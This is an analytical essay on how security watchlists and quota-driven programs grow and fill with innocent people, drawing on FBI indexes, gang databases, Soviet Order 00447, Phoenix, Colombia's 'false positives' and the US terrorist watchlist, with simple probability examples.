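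When the FBI removed people from the index in 1955, its field offices kept the cancelled cards for use in an all-out emergency. They destroyed a card only if the person became an informer or otherwise showed a complete break with subversive groups. In 1956 these cards became the basis of a revised Communist Index, a second list that the FBI had started in 1948 for people who didn't qualify for the first.

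The Communist Index had an even lower threshold. In early 1951 the New York office had 2,897 names on its Security Index and 42,000 on its Communist Index, and an FBI memo suggested that the same proportion nationwide would put more than 200,000 names on the Communist Index. By 1959 the revised index was down to about 13,000 names. A year later the Bureau renamed it the Reserve Index, with a special section for teachers, union organisers, writers, lawyers and others who might influence people "against the national interests". The Bureau suggested the novelist Norman Mailer, among others, for that section. The Church Committee found no sign that the FBI had ever told the Justice Department about this index.

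The FBI created the Rabble-Rouser Index out of fear of missing someone. During the race riots of 1967, a member of a presidential commission asked Hoover whether the FBI could identify the people creating the atmosphere for the riots. The Bureau set up the index three days later. At first it covered only people of national prominence, but by November it also included local activists. GAO reports that it held 250 names in early 1968, about 700 in 1969 and 1,131 in October 1970. The FBI discontinued it in 1971, after deciding to remove everyone who was also on the Security Index.

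Headquarters was often harder to satisfy than the agents who knew the person. The Church Committee describes a civil rights leader who advised Martin Luther King. The field office concluded that he was not a Communist sympathiser, but headquarters ordered it to continue the investigation. Headquarters conceded that there might be no evidence that he was a Communist, but added that "neither is there any substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist". Few people could produce such evidence, especially if they didn't know it was wanted.

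### The Administrative Index

In 1971 Congress repealed the Emergency Detention Act. FBI officials decided they still needed the index, arguing that subversives probably felt safer now and were therefore more dangerous. Hoover asked Attorney General John Mitchell to approve an "administrative index" of people who threatened internal security. He did not mention his officials' idea that the index could support a new detention program in a future emergency. Mitchell replied that the repeal didn't prohibit such an index, and that the Justice Department didn't want a copy.

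This removed an outside check. Justice Department lawyers had frequently taken people off the Security Index because the evidence would not have justified arrest, and FBI officials noted that the Bureau could now decide alone. Their new criteria had four categories:

1. All national leaders of revolutionary groups, other people in those groups who were prone to violence against people or had training in sabotage, spying or guerrilla warfare, national leaders of black separatist groups, unaffiliated revolutionaries prone to violence, and anyone else on the index with access to a key facility.
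2. Secondary leaders and active participants, and unaffiliated revolutionaries prone to violence against property.
3. Ordinary members within the past five years, leaders of front groups within the past three, and people with no such record who had a "revolutionary ideology" and seemed likely to exploit an emergency.
4. People who met none of these criteria but could influence others or were likely to give revolutionaries money or other help.

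The list that followed the repeal of the detention law was therefore somewhat longer, with about 13,000 names in January 1972. The FBI had to keep track of where everyone on it lived and worked, which meant reopening each case every 3 to 12 months. It had already fallen behind on the Security Index. In 1970, it had barely investigated some 6,900 people in the two lower priority groups for over a year, and it no longer knew where many of them were.

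Headquarters reviewed the system in 1972 because of the index's size and the work it created. It then limited the index to people who were "currently dangerous", and by November 1975 the list had shrunk by about 90%. The workload was probably not the only reason for the cut, since Hoover had died in May 1972 and Congress had begun to look into domestic intelligence. But both of the FBI's big cuts came when a long list was causing the bureau trouble.

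Even then, some names were hard to remove. In 1973 a field office recommended removing a 63-year-old woman because nothing she had ever done suggested she was a danger to national security. Headquarters refused, since she had once held leading positions in her group and there was no sign that her activities had changed.

### What the investigations found

GAO randomly sampled the domestic intelligence cases that ten FBI field offices worked on in 1974. For 797 cases on individuals, it compared the evidence at the start with the result. "Hard" evidence indicated that the person definitely belonged to a subversive or extremist group, or was willing to commit violence for its cause. "Medium" evidence indicated some association, such as attending a meeting. "Soft" evidence, such as a phone number that a member had called or a car parked near a meeting, indicated a possible connection.

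| Evidence at the start | Cases | Leader, member or violence-prone | Lesser association | No association found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 263 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Medium | 263 | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| Soft | 271 | 12% | 2% | 86% |

Someone who opens a case on a 12% chance is acting as if missing a member were about seven times worse than investigating an innocent person. That may be defensible for a short inquiry. The 12% applies to investigations, not list entries, so it doesn't measure the precision of any index. But the Bureau routinely considered everyone it investigated for the Administrative Index.

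The 81% figure may overstate the strength of the FBI's evidence. An informant's statement that someone was a member counted as hard evidence, and agents consulted informants in 83% of all cases, so the same informant may sometimes have both started a case and confirmed it. GAO could not rule this out because the Attorney General had denied it proper access to the investigative files.

Membership was also weak evidence that someone was dangerous. GAO estimated that of 17,528 cases on individuals, 1.3% led to a conviction and 2.7% gave the FBI advance knowledge of some planned activity. It accepted that the surveillance might have prevented violence that the figures didn't capture. That is possible, but one could defend a program that had prevented nothing in the same way.

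### Gang databases

Police gang databases usually have more specific criteria than "potentially dangerous". In California's shared database, CalGang, officers could generally enter anyone who met two criteria from a list that included admitting membership, having a gang tattoo, wearing gang clothing, spending time in a gang area and being seen with known members.

One street stop could satisfy several of these criteria at once. A teenager who lives in a gang area and stands outside his home with a cousin already in the database meets two of them, being in a gang area and being with a known member. Both follow from where he lives and who his family is. The rule about known members also helps a database grow, because each new entry makes that person's friends and relatives easier to add.

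In 2016 the California State Auditor examined CalGang, which then listed about 150,000 people. The auditors checked the records of 100 of them at four police agencies. The agencies lacked adequate support for 131 of the 563 criteria they had recorded (23%), and 13 of the 100 people should not have been in the database. The auditors tested whether the files supported the criteria, not whether the criteria identified gang members, so the other 87 were not necessarily gang members. The audit also found 42 people whose recorded age on entry was under one year, 28 of them supposedly listed because they had admitted to being gang members. The birth dates were probably wrong, but the police had not noticed the errors.

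Chicago's records were weaker still. In 2019 the city's Office of Inspector General reported that, over about two decades, police had labelled more than 134,000 people as gang members when arresting them. For more than 15,000 of those people, the records named no gang and gave no reason for the label. About 95% of those labelled were Black or Latino, so wrong labels would mostly harm Black and Latino people, though this figure alone doesn't show how many labels were wrong.

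London's Metropolitan Police started its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. Its definition of a gang member required reliable intelligence from more than one source. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that the Matrix listed 3,806 people, and that 40% of them had a "harm score" of zero, meaning the police had no recent record linking them to violence. That year the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Matrix didn't clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people who had been removed, much as the FBI's field offices had kept their cancelled cards. In 2022 the police settled a legal challenge by accepting that they had run the Matrix unlawfully and agreeing to remove more than 1,000 low-risk people. They have since closed it.

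### The 2025 points form

In March 2025 the US government used the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport Venezuelans whom it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. A scoring form disclosed in court set the threshold for identifying someone as a member at eight points. Admitting membership was worth ten. A tattoo that officers thought showed loyalty to the gang was worth four, as were gang insignia or clothing, so a tattoo and an item of clothing could be enough. However, the form instructed officers to consult a supervisor and a government lawyer if all the points came from symbols and associations.

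Robert Cerna, an immigration official, said in a sworn statement that officers had vetted each man carefully and had not relied on tattoos alone. He acknowledged that many of the men had no criminal record in the United States, but argued that the lack of specific information about them "actually highlights the risk they pose". The FBI had made the same argument about sleepers. By this reasoning, a man's record can't help to clear him, because not having a criminal record counts against him too.

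The court rulings described here dealt mainly with procedure and with the government's power to use the act, and none addressed how often eight points identified a real member. In April 2025 the Supreme Court lifted an order that had blocked the deportations, but held that the men must have notice and a chance to challenge their removal. In May it ruled that about 24 hours' notice, without information on how to contest removal, was not enough. In September an appeals court panel ruled that the government could not use the act in this way because there had been no invasion, and the full court then agreed to rehear the case.

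### Do written criteria help?

A points form can combine evidence soundly. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A form could therefore give each item points in proportion to the logarithm of its ratio and set the pass mark to match the agency's threshold. The agency would need to know how common each item is among members and among other people, and whether the items tend to occur together.

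Suppose 1% of the men officers check are gang members, and a certain tattoo and a style of clothing are each four times as common among members as among the other men. If the two are independent, a man with both has odds of 16/99, or a 14% chance, of being a member. If everyone with the tattoo also wears the clothes, the clothes add no information, and the chance is 4%. Ronna Rísquez, a Venezuelan journalist who wrote a book about Tren de Aragua, has said that tattoos don't identify its members. If so, a tattoo would be about as common among the other men as among members.

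Failing to check evidence weakens the strongest criteria most. If half of gang members would admit membership when stopped, but only one non-member in 1,000 would falsely claim it, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 500 and raises the probability of membership from 1% to 83%. If officers also record an admission for 2% of the people who made none, through carelessness or dishonesty, the ratio falls to about 24, and a recorded admission raises the probability to only 20%. Adding more criteria to the form wouldn't fix this, because the same officers would fill them in.

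Written criteria still have an advantage over a standard such as "potentially dangerous" because an outsider can check whether they were met. California's auditors could look for the evidence behind each of the 563 items, but nobody could have checked Hoover's judgement that a person might be dangerous one day in that way. This advantage depends on somebody doing the checking. In 2020, after an investigation into Los Angeles officers accused of inventing gang admissions on their interview cards, California's attorney general cut off access to every CalGang entry made by the city's police, about a quarter of the database.

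## Quotas: the Soviet mass operations, Phoenix and Colombia

A low threshold allows officers to add doubtful names to a list, and a quota gives them a reason to do it. Headquarters usually can't tell whether a district has listed the right people, but it can count the names, so in some programs it has told each district how many people to find, arrest or kill. Even a quota that is realistic at first gets harder to fill honestly as the police catch the people they were looking for.

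In a hypothetical district with 200 members of a secret organisation, the police find 10% of the remaining members each month. Their quota is 20 people a month, and they fill any shortfall with people who are not members.

| Month | Members found | Others added | Precision that month | Precision of all arrests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 59% | 78% |
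| 9 | 9 | 11 | 43% | 68% |
| 12 | 6 | 14 | 31% | 60% |

By the end of the year the police have arrested 240 people, about 144 of them members. They are as good at finding members in month 12 as in month 1, but fewer are left to find. A chief who arrested only members would report 20 arrests in the first month and 6 in the last, and would look lazy compared with neighbouring chiefs.

If the organisation recruited 20 new members every month, the police could keep meeting the same quota by arresting only real members. Both districts would report the same figures to headquarters, which could tell the districts apart only by checking who had been arrested.

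### Order No. 00447

In 1937 Stalin expected war and wanted to remove anyone who might help an invader. That July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, told each region to register the criminals and former kulaks (better-off peasants, whom the state had deported in large numbers) who had come home after their sentences. The regions had five days to report how many of them to shoot and how many to imprison. The Hoover Institution's *The Great Terror*, by Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov, traces what happened to these figures.

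Moscow province reported 41,305 people and Western Siberia about 26,000. Nikolai Ezhov, who headed the NKVD (the political police), reduced both figures. His *Operational Order No. 00447* (1937) set a "limit" for the Moscow region of 5,000 people to shoot and 30,000 to send to camps or prisons, and for Western Siberia of 5,000 and 12,000. In each region a panel of three, usually the NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor, would pass sentence, and the operation was to last four months.

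The limits were formally ceilings, and NeMoskva (2025) quotes the clause that forbade regional chiefs to exceed them on their own authority. But the chiefs could ask for more, and Omsk's chief did so on 1 August, four days before the operation officially began. He had already arrested more than 3,000 people against a limit of 3,500, and he boasted of a "Stakhanovite" pace, after the miner whom Soviet propaganda celebrated for beating his production target. Stalin raised Omsk's limit for executions from 1,000 to 8,000. By 10 December the region had sentenced 11,050 people to death, 50 more than its latest limit, and its new chief wrote to Ezhov for approval of the extra 50.

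*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) gives the national figures, from work by the historians Iunge and Binner.

| | To be shot | To be imprisoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the order | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases the Politburo approved | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases the NKVD alone approved | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
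| All approved | 356,105 | 397,210 | 753,315 |
| Sentences passed | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

Prison sentences reached about twice their original limit, and death sentences five times theirs. The regions exceeded their approved totals by 2% overall and by 9% for executions, so most of the growth came from requests that were granted. Historians disagree about who granted them. Jansen and Petrov think Stalin probably also approved the NKVD's increases, in notes or by word of mouth, while Gregory and colleagues find it unclear whether these increases even reached the top of the NKVD. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) traces the regions' part in setting the first limits, choosing the target groups and extending the deadline.

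A numerical limit need not inflate a list if leaders are willing to refuse requests to exceed it. Stalin's government had once treated limits as ceilings. In 1930, during its campaign against the kulaks, some regions wanted to deport more people than the plan allowed, and the party leadership refused. The government had set a limit of 60,000 for executions and camp sentences, and about 65,000 people were shot or imprisoned in the campaign's first months.

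In 1937 the leadership in Moscow encouraged the regions to ask for higher limits. Ezhov met the regional chiefs that July. Sergei Mironov of Western Siberia later said that Ezhov threatened chiefs who showed "operational inertness", had several of them arrested and sent the rest home depressed. Another chief, Uspenskii, said his colleagues "tried to surpass each other" with huge figures. Both men were under arrest when they testified and had good reason to shift the blame. Mironov also got some details wrong, since Ezhov promoted two of the chiefs Mironov said he had arrested. But other chiefs did disappear that month, and fear and ambition would both have led a chief to ask for a higher limit.

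### Where the names came from

Officers first took names from the registers of returned kulaks and criminals. When those ran short, they arrested whomever they could. An NKVD man from Tiumen testified that his unit usually made arbitrary arrests and accused people of belonging to groups that did not exist. On some days he presented 50 or 60 cases an hour to the panel. A police official said the instruction in Saratov was to include everyone the police had already picked up, whether or not they had committed any particular crime. Some officers chose victims because they had large apartments, which the NKVD then took over.

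Interrogation supplied more names. Investigators were sometimes expected to get several dozen confessions in a day, and they told each other what prisoners had said so that the next prisoner could repeat it. In a Novosibirsk case, one confession implicated five more conspirators and two witnesses. Each round of confessions became a reason to enlarge the quota, because an office that received new names and didn't ask for a higher quota risked being accused of protecting enemies.

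Boris Berman, the NKVD chief in Belorussia, complained that he could not fill his quota in the purge of the party, which ran alongside the mass operations. After receiving yet another allocation of old communists to arrest, he asked a party official, "Where can I find them? There are no more left."

Mass killing also happened without quotas. In separate operations against Poles, Germans and other national minorities, Moscow let the regions arrest as many people as they liked. The authorities sentenced 74% of the people convicted in those operations to death, compared with 50% under Order No. 00447. Even without quotas, the lists included many people outside the stated target group. Just over a third of the people convicted in the German operation were German, and in the Perm region only 390 of the 4,142 people arrested were.

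### A ruler who accepts killing innocents

Gregory and colleagues asked whether a ruler who cared only about staying in power might rationally order such an operation. In their model a share *a* of the population are enemies, and the ruler expects a revolt if that share stays above some level *r*. The police label each person an enemy or not, and are right with probability *q*. By the precision formula, the share of real enemies among the people they label as enemies is

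*s* = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)).

If the ruler kills or imprisons a share *m* of the population, all of them labelled as enemies, the share of enemies among everyone else becomes (*a* − *sm*) / (1 − *m*). Setting that equal to *r* gives the number he needs to remove:

*m* = (*a* − *r*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose that a country has a million people, 5% of them enemies, and that the ruler feels safe at 3%.

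| Police label people correctly | People removed | Innocent people among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 20,600 | 0 | 100% |
| 99% | 24,700 | 4,000 | 84% |
| 90% | 68,600 | 46,600 | 32% |
| 70% | 252,000 | 224,400 | 11% |

*Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) uses a model to show that when information about enemies is poor, a rational dictator will knowingly kill people who aren't enemies. In the model, as the police get worse at telling enemies from other people, the dictator removes more people, because each removal does less to reduce the share of enemies. At 90% accuracy, he removes more people than there are enemies in the whole country. Each removal also harms him somewhat, so he might prefer to hold elections if the number gets too high.

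The 2007 paper quotes Stalin as saying that killing party members would serve its purpose even if only 5% of them were real enemies. By the threshold formula, this implies that he considered missing an enemy 19 times as bad as killing an innocent person. Ezhov told his officers to expect that some innocent people would die. Decades later Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, said that only "one or two out of ten" people had been wrongly caught, but he was defending his own part in the terror and gave no basis for the figure.

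There is less evidence for the model itself. Gregory and colleagues studied three Soviet campaigns and say they can show only whether the facts are consistent with the model. They argue that the police could identify a kulak in 1930 from his land and livestock, but that the categories in 1937 were so vague that the police had worse information even though they had more informers. About a third of the people arrested in 1930 were shot or imprisoned, compared with 85% in 1937.

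However, nobody measured *a*, *r* or *q*. The paper infers them from the same history that the model is supposed to explain. It describes Stalin as more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which on its own should have meant fewer killings, but elsewhere calls 1937 a time of high insecurity. It also rates the information behind the national operations as extremely good, even though most victims of the German operation weren't German. The model assumes that officials do exactly what the ruler wants, so it can explain why Stalin tolerated innocent victims but not why the regions competed to supply them. The authors accept that it doesn't account for the huge overshoot of the first limits.

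### Goals and counting rules in Phoenix

The Phoenix program targeted a clandestine organisation that really existed, and its managers tried several times to count results more strictly. The CIA launched it in 1967, and the South Vietnamese government formally adopted its own side of the program in 1968 as Phung Hoang. Phoenix had almost no forces of its own. Its district offices were supposed to get the police, army, militias and defector program to share what they knew about the Viet Cong infrastructure (VCI), so that one of them could act on it. South Vietnamese officials ran the offices, and about 450 American military personnel advised them, according to the CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973). The agency wrote this briefing for William Colby, who had overseen the program and was about to face questions from the Senate.

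Each area had a neutralization goal based on the estimated number of VCI there, local security and the forces available. The briefing says that the South Vietnamese wanted quotas "to get a real push against the infrastructure". In 1969 the national goal was 1,800 neutralizations a month. A district could count every neutralization in its area, whichever agency was responsible.

Whether a case counted as a neutralization depended on the suspect's class. Class A covered leaders and party members, class B covered less important full-time workers, and class C covered followers, including ordinary guerrillas, people who paid taxes to the Viet Cong and even residents of areas under its control. *Can We "Neutralize" the VCI?* (1971), a memo from the American embassy in Saigon, notes that the statistics once included class C but later left it out. The early totals could therefore count a villager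 as part of the infrastructure because he had paid a tax that armed men demanded.

In February 1969 the Americans and South Vietnamese began applying stricter rules for identifying VCI. The monthly count fell from 2,393 in January to 1,230. Captures fell by 58% but killings by only 31%. A quieter month may explain some of the drop, but the smaller fall in killings is also what one would expect if the new rules were easier to apply to prisoners, whom officers could question, than to the dead.

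From 1970 a captured suspect counted only if he was sentenced to at least a year. Before that, a district could arrest a man, count him, release him and perhaps arrest him again. Provincial committees could detain suspects without a full trial for up to two years at a time, but the average term was nine to twelve months, so the new rule must have excluded many arrests. It may also have tempted some committees to impose a year's detention when they would otherwise have imposed six months.

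| Year | Defected | Captured | Killed | Total | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2,229 | 11,288 | 2,259 | 15,776 | 14% |
| 1969 | 4,832 | 8,515 | 6,187 | 19,534 | 32% |
| 1970 | 7,745 | 6,405 | 8,191 | 22,341 | 37% |
| 1971 | 5,621 | 5,012 | 7,057 | 17,690 | 40% |
| 1972 | 1,586 | 2,138 | 2,675 | 6,399 | 42% |

Stricter rules removed captures from the count, so the rising share of deaths does not prove that Phoenix turned into a killing program. But the rules did make dead suspects the easiest to count, because they didn't have to be sentenced and couldn't be released. This conflicted with the program's guidance, under which officers were to prefer defections and captures because a living person could supply information.

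Rank was also easy to inflate after a death. Managers set separate goals for senior VCI so that districts couldn't fill the whole quota with minor ones. The share of neutralizations at district level or above then rose from about 13% in 1968 to 24% in 1970, though only about 10% of the VCI worked at those levels. Phoenix may have been hitting the leadership, as its supporters concluded, but the share would also have risen if officers who needed a district official assigned that rank to unidentified bodies. According to the embassy memo, operations against a specific suspect produced only about a quarter of all neutralizations, so in most cases somebody had to decide afterward who the person was.

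### Do the Phoenix totals add up?

The embassy memo counts more than 55,000 neutralizations from 1968 to 1970. Over the same period, the estimated strength of the VCI fell from 85,000–100,000 to 65,000–75,000, a drop of 10,000 to 35,000. That leaves 20,000 to 45,000 neutralizations that did not reduce the organisation's size.

New recruits could explain much of this. According to the memo, the VCI had been able to replace up to half of its losses each year. If it replaced half of the 55,000, the net loss would be 27,500, which is within the estimated range. Some captured or defecting members also rejoined the Viet Cong after their release, though American officials disagreed about how many. The totals therefore don't show that the list included innocent people.

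They don't rule out thousands of them either. The memo doesn't explain where the replacement rate came from. If analysts calculated it by subtracting the fall in strength from the number of neutralizations, they assumed that every neutralized person had been a member, and they would have counted an innocent farmer as a member whom the Viet Cong had replaced.

The strength estimates are uncertain too. Rowley (2017), in *The Phoenix with an Eagle's Wings*, puts the best estimates for 1967 at 80,000 to 150,000. The CIA estimated 80,000 to 100,000 in March 1970, and the American military estimated 65,000 in December 1971. The military used a narrower definition, and the CIA warned that comparing the two figures would exaggerate the decline. By mid-1973, after 81,740 neutralizations in five years, estimates still ranged from 50,000 to 70,000 members, of whom South Vietnamese intelligence had identified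 at least 26,000.

### Whether Phoenix worked

In *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled "The Phoenix Program"* (1969), the CIA defended the goals against the charge that they were arbitrary, arguing that any useful goal combines what people can already do with a margin to make them try harder. It reported 12,156 neutralizations in the first eight months of 1969 against a goal of 14,400, or 84%, and thought this creditable because the stricter rules had come in after the goals were set. The memo's monthly table adds up to 13,333, or 93% of the goal, and the memo doesn't explain the difference.

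The general point about goals is fair, and most organisations use them. But the CIA also argued that results so close to the goal showed the goal was realistic, when they would be just as close if officers were padding their reports to reach it. The embassy memo lists "unjustified arrests to meet quotas" among the complaints against the program, along with long detention before a hearing and bribes for release. It doesn't indicate how common these practices were.

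Rowley thinks Phoenix was highly effective until the Americans withdrew, but that its quotas were flawed. Finding a senior official takes far more work than finding a village one, so advisers and their South Vietnamese colleagues would struggle to both meet the monthly quota and pursue the leadership. The historian John Prados criticised the program for failing to reach the senior ranks, because only 12.9% of those neutralized in 1968 were at district level or higher. Mark Moyar replied that any hierarchy has far more people at the bottom. If about 10% of the VCI were at district level or higher, and the recorded ranks were right, the 12.9% figure does not show that the program failed.

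Other historians disagree in less predictable ways about how much Phoenix hurt the VCI. Dale Andradé believes it was doing real damage by the early 1970s. Moyar agrees that the VCI suffered badly but credits local militias, the reconnaissance units and the defector program rather than the office that coordinated them. Douglas Valentine and Alfred McCoy call Phoenix a campaign of terror or murder and think it did little serious damage to the VCI. Marilyn Young thinks it had an effect and was also cruel and corrupt.

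The better evidence that the program had an effect comes from the Viet Cong. Captured documents show officials worrying about Phung Hoang, splitting their members into isolated groups and planning to infiltrate its offices. Defectors described poor morale and smaller local committees. But the leadership survived mostly intact, and the embassy memo reports estimates that the VCI could still expose nearly 60% of the population to at least two hours of propaganda a week. None of this settles how many of the people counted were members, because a program can do real damage to an organisation while also arresting or killing many people who don't belong to it.

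### Rewards for kills in Colombia

Under President Álvaro Uribe, who took office in 2002, the Colombian army judged its units largely by how many guerrillas they killed. Kills could bring leave, medals and promotion, and a secret Defence Ministry directive in 2005 set cash rewards for information leading to a guerrilla's capture or death. Some units murdered civilians and then reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Recruiters offered poor young men work in another part of the country, and soldiers then shot them and placed weapons beside the bodies. The murders became a national scandal in 2008, when families in Soacha, a poor town next to Bogotá, learned that their missing sons lay in graves hundreds of kilometres away.

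Colombians call these killings "false positives" because soldiers called a successful operation a "positive". The soldiers knew that their victims weren't guerrillas, so the term is misleading if it suggests mistaken identity. Guerrillas are harder to find than civilians and they shoot back, so if soldiers get the same reward for killing either, the main practical deterrent to killing a civilian is the chance of an investigation.

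Acemoglu, Fergusson, Robinson and colleagues (2020) tested this reasoning in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*. If it was right, strong rewards should have been more dangerous where the local justice system was weak and where army brigades were under colonels, who had more to gain from promotion than generals did. They compared municipalities before and during the years of strong rewards, and found that documented killings of civilians rose more in both kinds of place. Where colonels commanded more of the brigades, the local courts also got worse, and the researchers found no clear improvement in security.

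The army did not assign colonels at random, so those municipalities may have differed in other ways. Killings are also less likely to come to light where investigators are weak. The study still found more killings in those places, so any undercount probably made the effect of weak justice look smaller than it was.

In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal Colombia set up after its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, reported at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. Uribe rejected the figure. Prosecutors had earlier counted 2,248 over a much longer period. The tribunal reached its higher number by combining their records with those of other state bodies and human rights groups.

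## Errors, outdated entries and removal: the US terrorist watchlist

A list can also grow without a quota or a change in its threshold, because officers add names and seldom remove them. Suppose an agency adds 10,000 people a year, all of whom meet the criteria when added. Each year, 10% of the people who still meet the criteria stop meeting them because they leave the organisation or die. If the agency never removes anyone, the list looks like this just after each year's additions.

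| Years | People listed | Still meet the criteria | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 41,000 | 82% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 65,100 | 65% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 87,800 | 44% |

After 20 years, more than half the entries are wrong, even though no informer lied and no officer misjudged a report. The agency would miss these errors if it checked only whether each nomination was justified when it was made.

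The consolidated US terrorist watchlist is useful for studying this problem because auditors have examined its files several times. The files also contain ordinary mistakes, including one that took a lawsuit and almost nine years to explain.

### Reasonable suspicion and its exceptions

The main standard for listing a person is reasonable suspicion that they are engaged in terrorism, have been, or intend to be. Preparing or aiding terrorism also counts. Official guidance from 2013, which The Intercept published the next year, ruled out hunches but did not require "concrete facts". Under that guidance, officers were not to dismiss a report automatically because it came from a single source, such as a stranger who walked into an embassy or a post on social media.

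Nobody has attached a probability to "reasonable suspicion". Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* points out that officers can nominate someone who probably does not meet the criteria, and that they may count race or religion if it isn't the only reason. An officer who lists anyone with at least a 20% chance of being a terrorist treats missing a terrorist as four times as bad as listing an innocent person. Many people would accept that ratio for an extra bag search, but fewer would for a ban on flying.

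The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision on each nomination. According to a government court filing, agencies made 468,749 nominations in fiscal year 2013 and the center rejected 4,915, or about 1%. The low rejection rate could mean that agencies nominate carefully, or that the center can check only whether the paperwork meets the standard.

The list's bottom tier holds people included as exceptions to this standard. Under the 2013 guidance, they could include some foreign spouses and children of suspects. The center sends these entries to the Departments of State and Homeland Security for visa and immigration checks, so a person can have trouble getting a visa because of someone else's record.

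The government shares entries that meet the standard much more widely. According to GAO, agencies use the watchlist in decisions including those on passports, security clearances, immigration benefits and background checks for firearms. In 2019 the government acknowledged in court that more than 1,400 private bodies, such as university and hospital police forces, also had access to it. An officer who nominates someone may have only an airport search in mind, and is unlikely to learn what other users do with the name.

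### The failed bombing of December 2009

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives in his underwear. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria five weeks earlier that his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. Officials entered the son in the large classified database that feeds the watchlist, but judged that they had too little information to put him on the watchlist. Somebody at the State Department misspelled his name when checking for a visa and missed that he had a valid one. The Senate Intelligence Committee later identified 14 points at which the agencies had failed.

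The government responded by making it easier to add people to the list. The Washington Post reported in December 2010 that officials could now list someone on the basis of a single tip if they thought it credible. The government also widened the criteria for the No Fly List.

| Date | People on the watchlist | People on the No Fly List |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | About 400,000 | Under 4,000 |
| August 2013 | 680,000 | 47,000 |
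| June 2016 | About 1 million | 81,000 |
| January 2025 report | More than 1 million | – |

These figures come from officials, auditors and leaked documents, and may be based on different counting methods. The January 2025 figure is from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. It is about half the 2 million that the press reported for the end of 2023, possibly because one is a count of records and the other a count of people.

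The No Fly List grew more than tenfold in under four years. Some of that growth came from wider criteria and so isn't list inflation, but wider criteria are unlikely to explain all of it, because the standard of evidence fell at the same time. According to a leaked document from 2013, about 280,000 people on the watchlist, or 41%, had no recognised affiliation with a terrorist group. That would be consistent with a list containing many harmless people, though officials could fairly reply that someone who plans an attack alone has no affiliation either.

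Abdulmutallab's father knew his son well, gave his own name and had nothing to gain, so his warning deserved far more weight than an average tip. But a rule that "one credible tip is enough" also accepts tips from an estranged husband or a business rival if an officer finds him believable. If one person in 100,000 is a terrorist, and a terrorist is 1,000 times more likely than anyone else to be named in a tip, a person named in a tip still has only about a 1% chance of being a terrorist.

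### Matching names to people

A watchlist entry has no effect until a computer or a clerk matches a traveller to it. Airlines used to do this matching themselves, mostly by name. In 2004 airline staff repeatedly stopped Senator Edward Kennedy because a suspect had used a similar name. The Transportation Security Administration took over the matching from 2009 and began to require each passenger's full name, sex and date of birth, which makes it much easier to tell apart people with common names.

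The rule for matching travellers to the list also has a threshold. In a hypothetical example, 100 million people fly in a year, and 1,000 of them are on the list. A strict rule that requires an exact name and date of birth identifies 800 of the 1,000 and wrongly matches one in a million other travellers, or 100 people. A loose rule that accepts similar spellings and nearby dates identifies 950 but wrongly matches one in 20,000, or 5,000 people. By switching from the strict rule to the loose one, the agency would find 150 more listed travellers but wrongly stop 4,900 more people.

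A strict matching rule can also miss people who are on the list. Before Tamerlan Tsarnaev helped to bomb the Boston Marathon in 2013, the authorities had an alert on him under the spelling "Tsarnayev", and congressional investigators thought this might be why border officers didn't question him when he returned from Russia in 2012. Transliterated names have several reasonable spellings, so people whose names were originally written in Arabic or Cyrillic script are more likely to be missed if they are guilty and to be confused with someone else if they are innocent.

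The oversight board found that 40% of the people whom screeners first flag as possible matches turn out not to be the person on the list. That figure measures errors in matching, not in the entries themselves. The two kinds of error compound, so if 70% of entries were correct (an invented figure), only 42% of first alerts (70% of the remaining 60%) would involve a person who belonged on the list.

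Most people mistaken for someone on the watchlist get through after a second check, which delays them. Border officers can create an override so that the mistake doesn't recur. Airport security keeps a "cleared list" of travellers who have complained, and gives them a seven-digit number to enter whenever they buy a ticket. The number helps only people who know to ask for it and remember to use it.

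### What the auditors found

In 2007, the Justice Department's Inspector General audited the Terrorist Screening Center and found errors or inconsistencies in about 38% of 105 records that had already passed the center's routine quality checks. The most detailed figures come from the Inspector General's 2009 audit, which tested the work of three FBI field offices.

| Test | Cases tested | Failures | Share |
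|---|---|---|---|
| FBI nominated the people its policy required | 216 | 32 | 15% |
| FBI completed the nomination on time | 95 | 74 | 78% |
| Agent added newly discovered passport numbers and similar details | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| FBI removed the person after closing the case, where required | 85 | 7 | 8% |
| FBI removed the person on time | 85 | 61 | 72% |

For the last row, the auditors used the FBI's deadline of ten working days for nominations, because it had no deadline for removals at the time. Even so, the FBI took 60 days on average in those 61 cases, and screening officers encountered nine of the people 13 times in the meantime.

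The 8% is low because the auditors started from recently closed cases, where an agent had a closing form to complete and a reason to think about the watchlist. The older records were much worse. Of the 68,669 identities attributed to the FBI, 35%, or nearly 24,000, had no link to a current terrorism case. The ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* quotes one of the group's directors as saying that the audit "strongly suggests" that hundreds of thousands of people are wrongly identified as terrorists.

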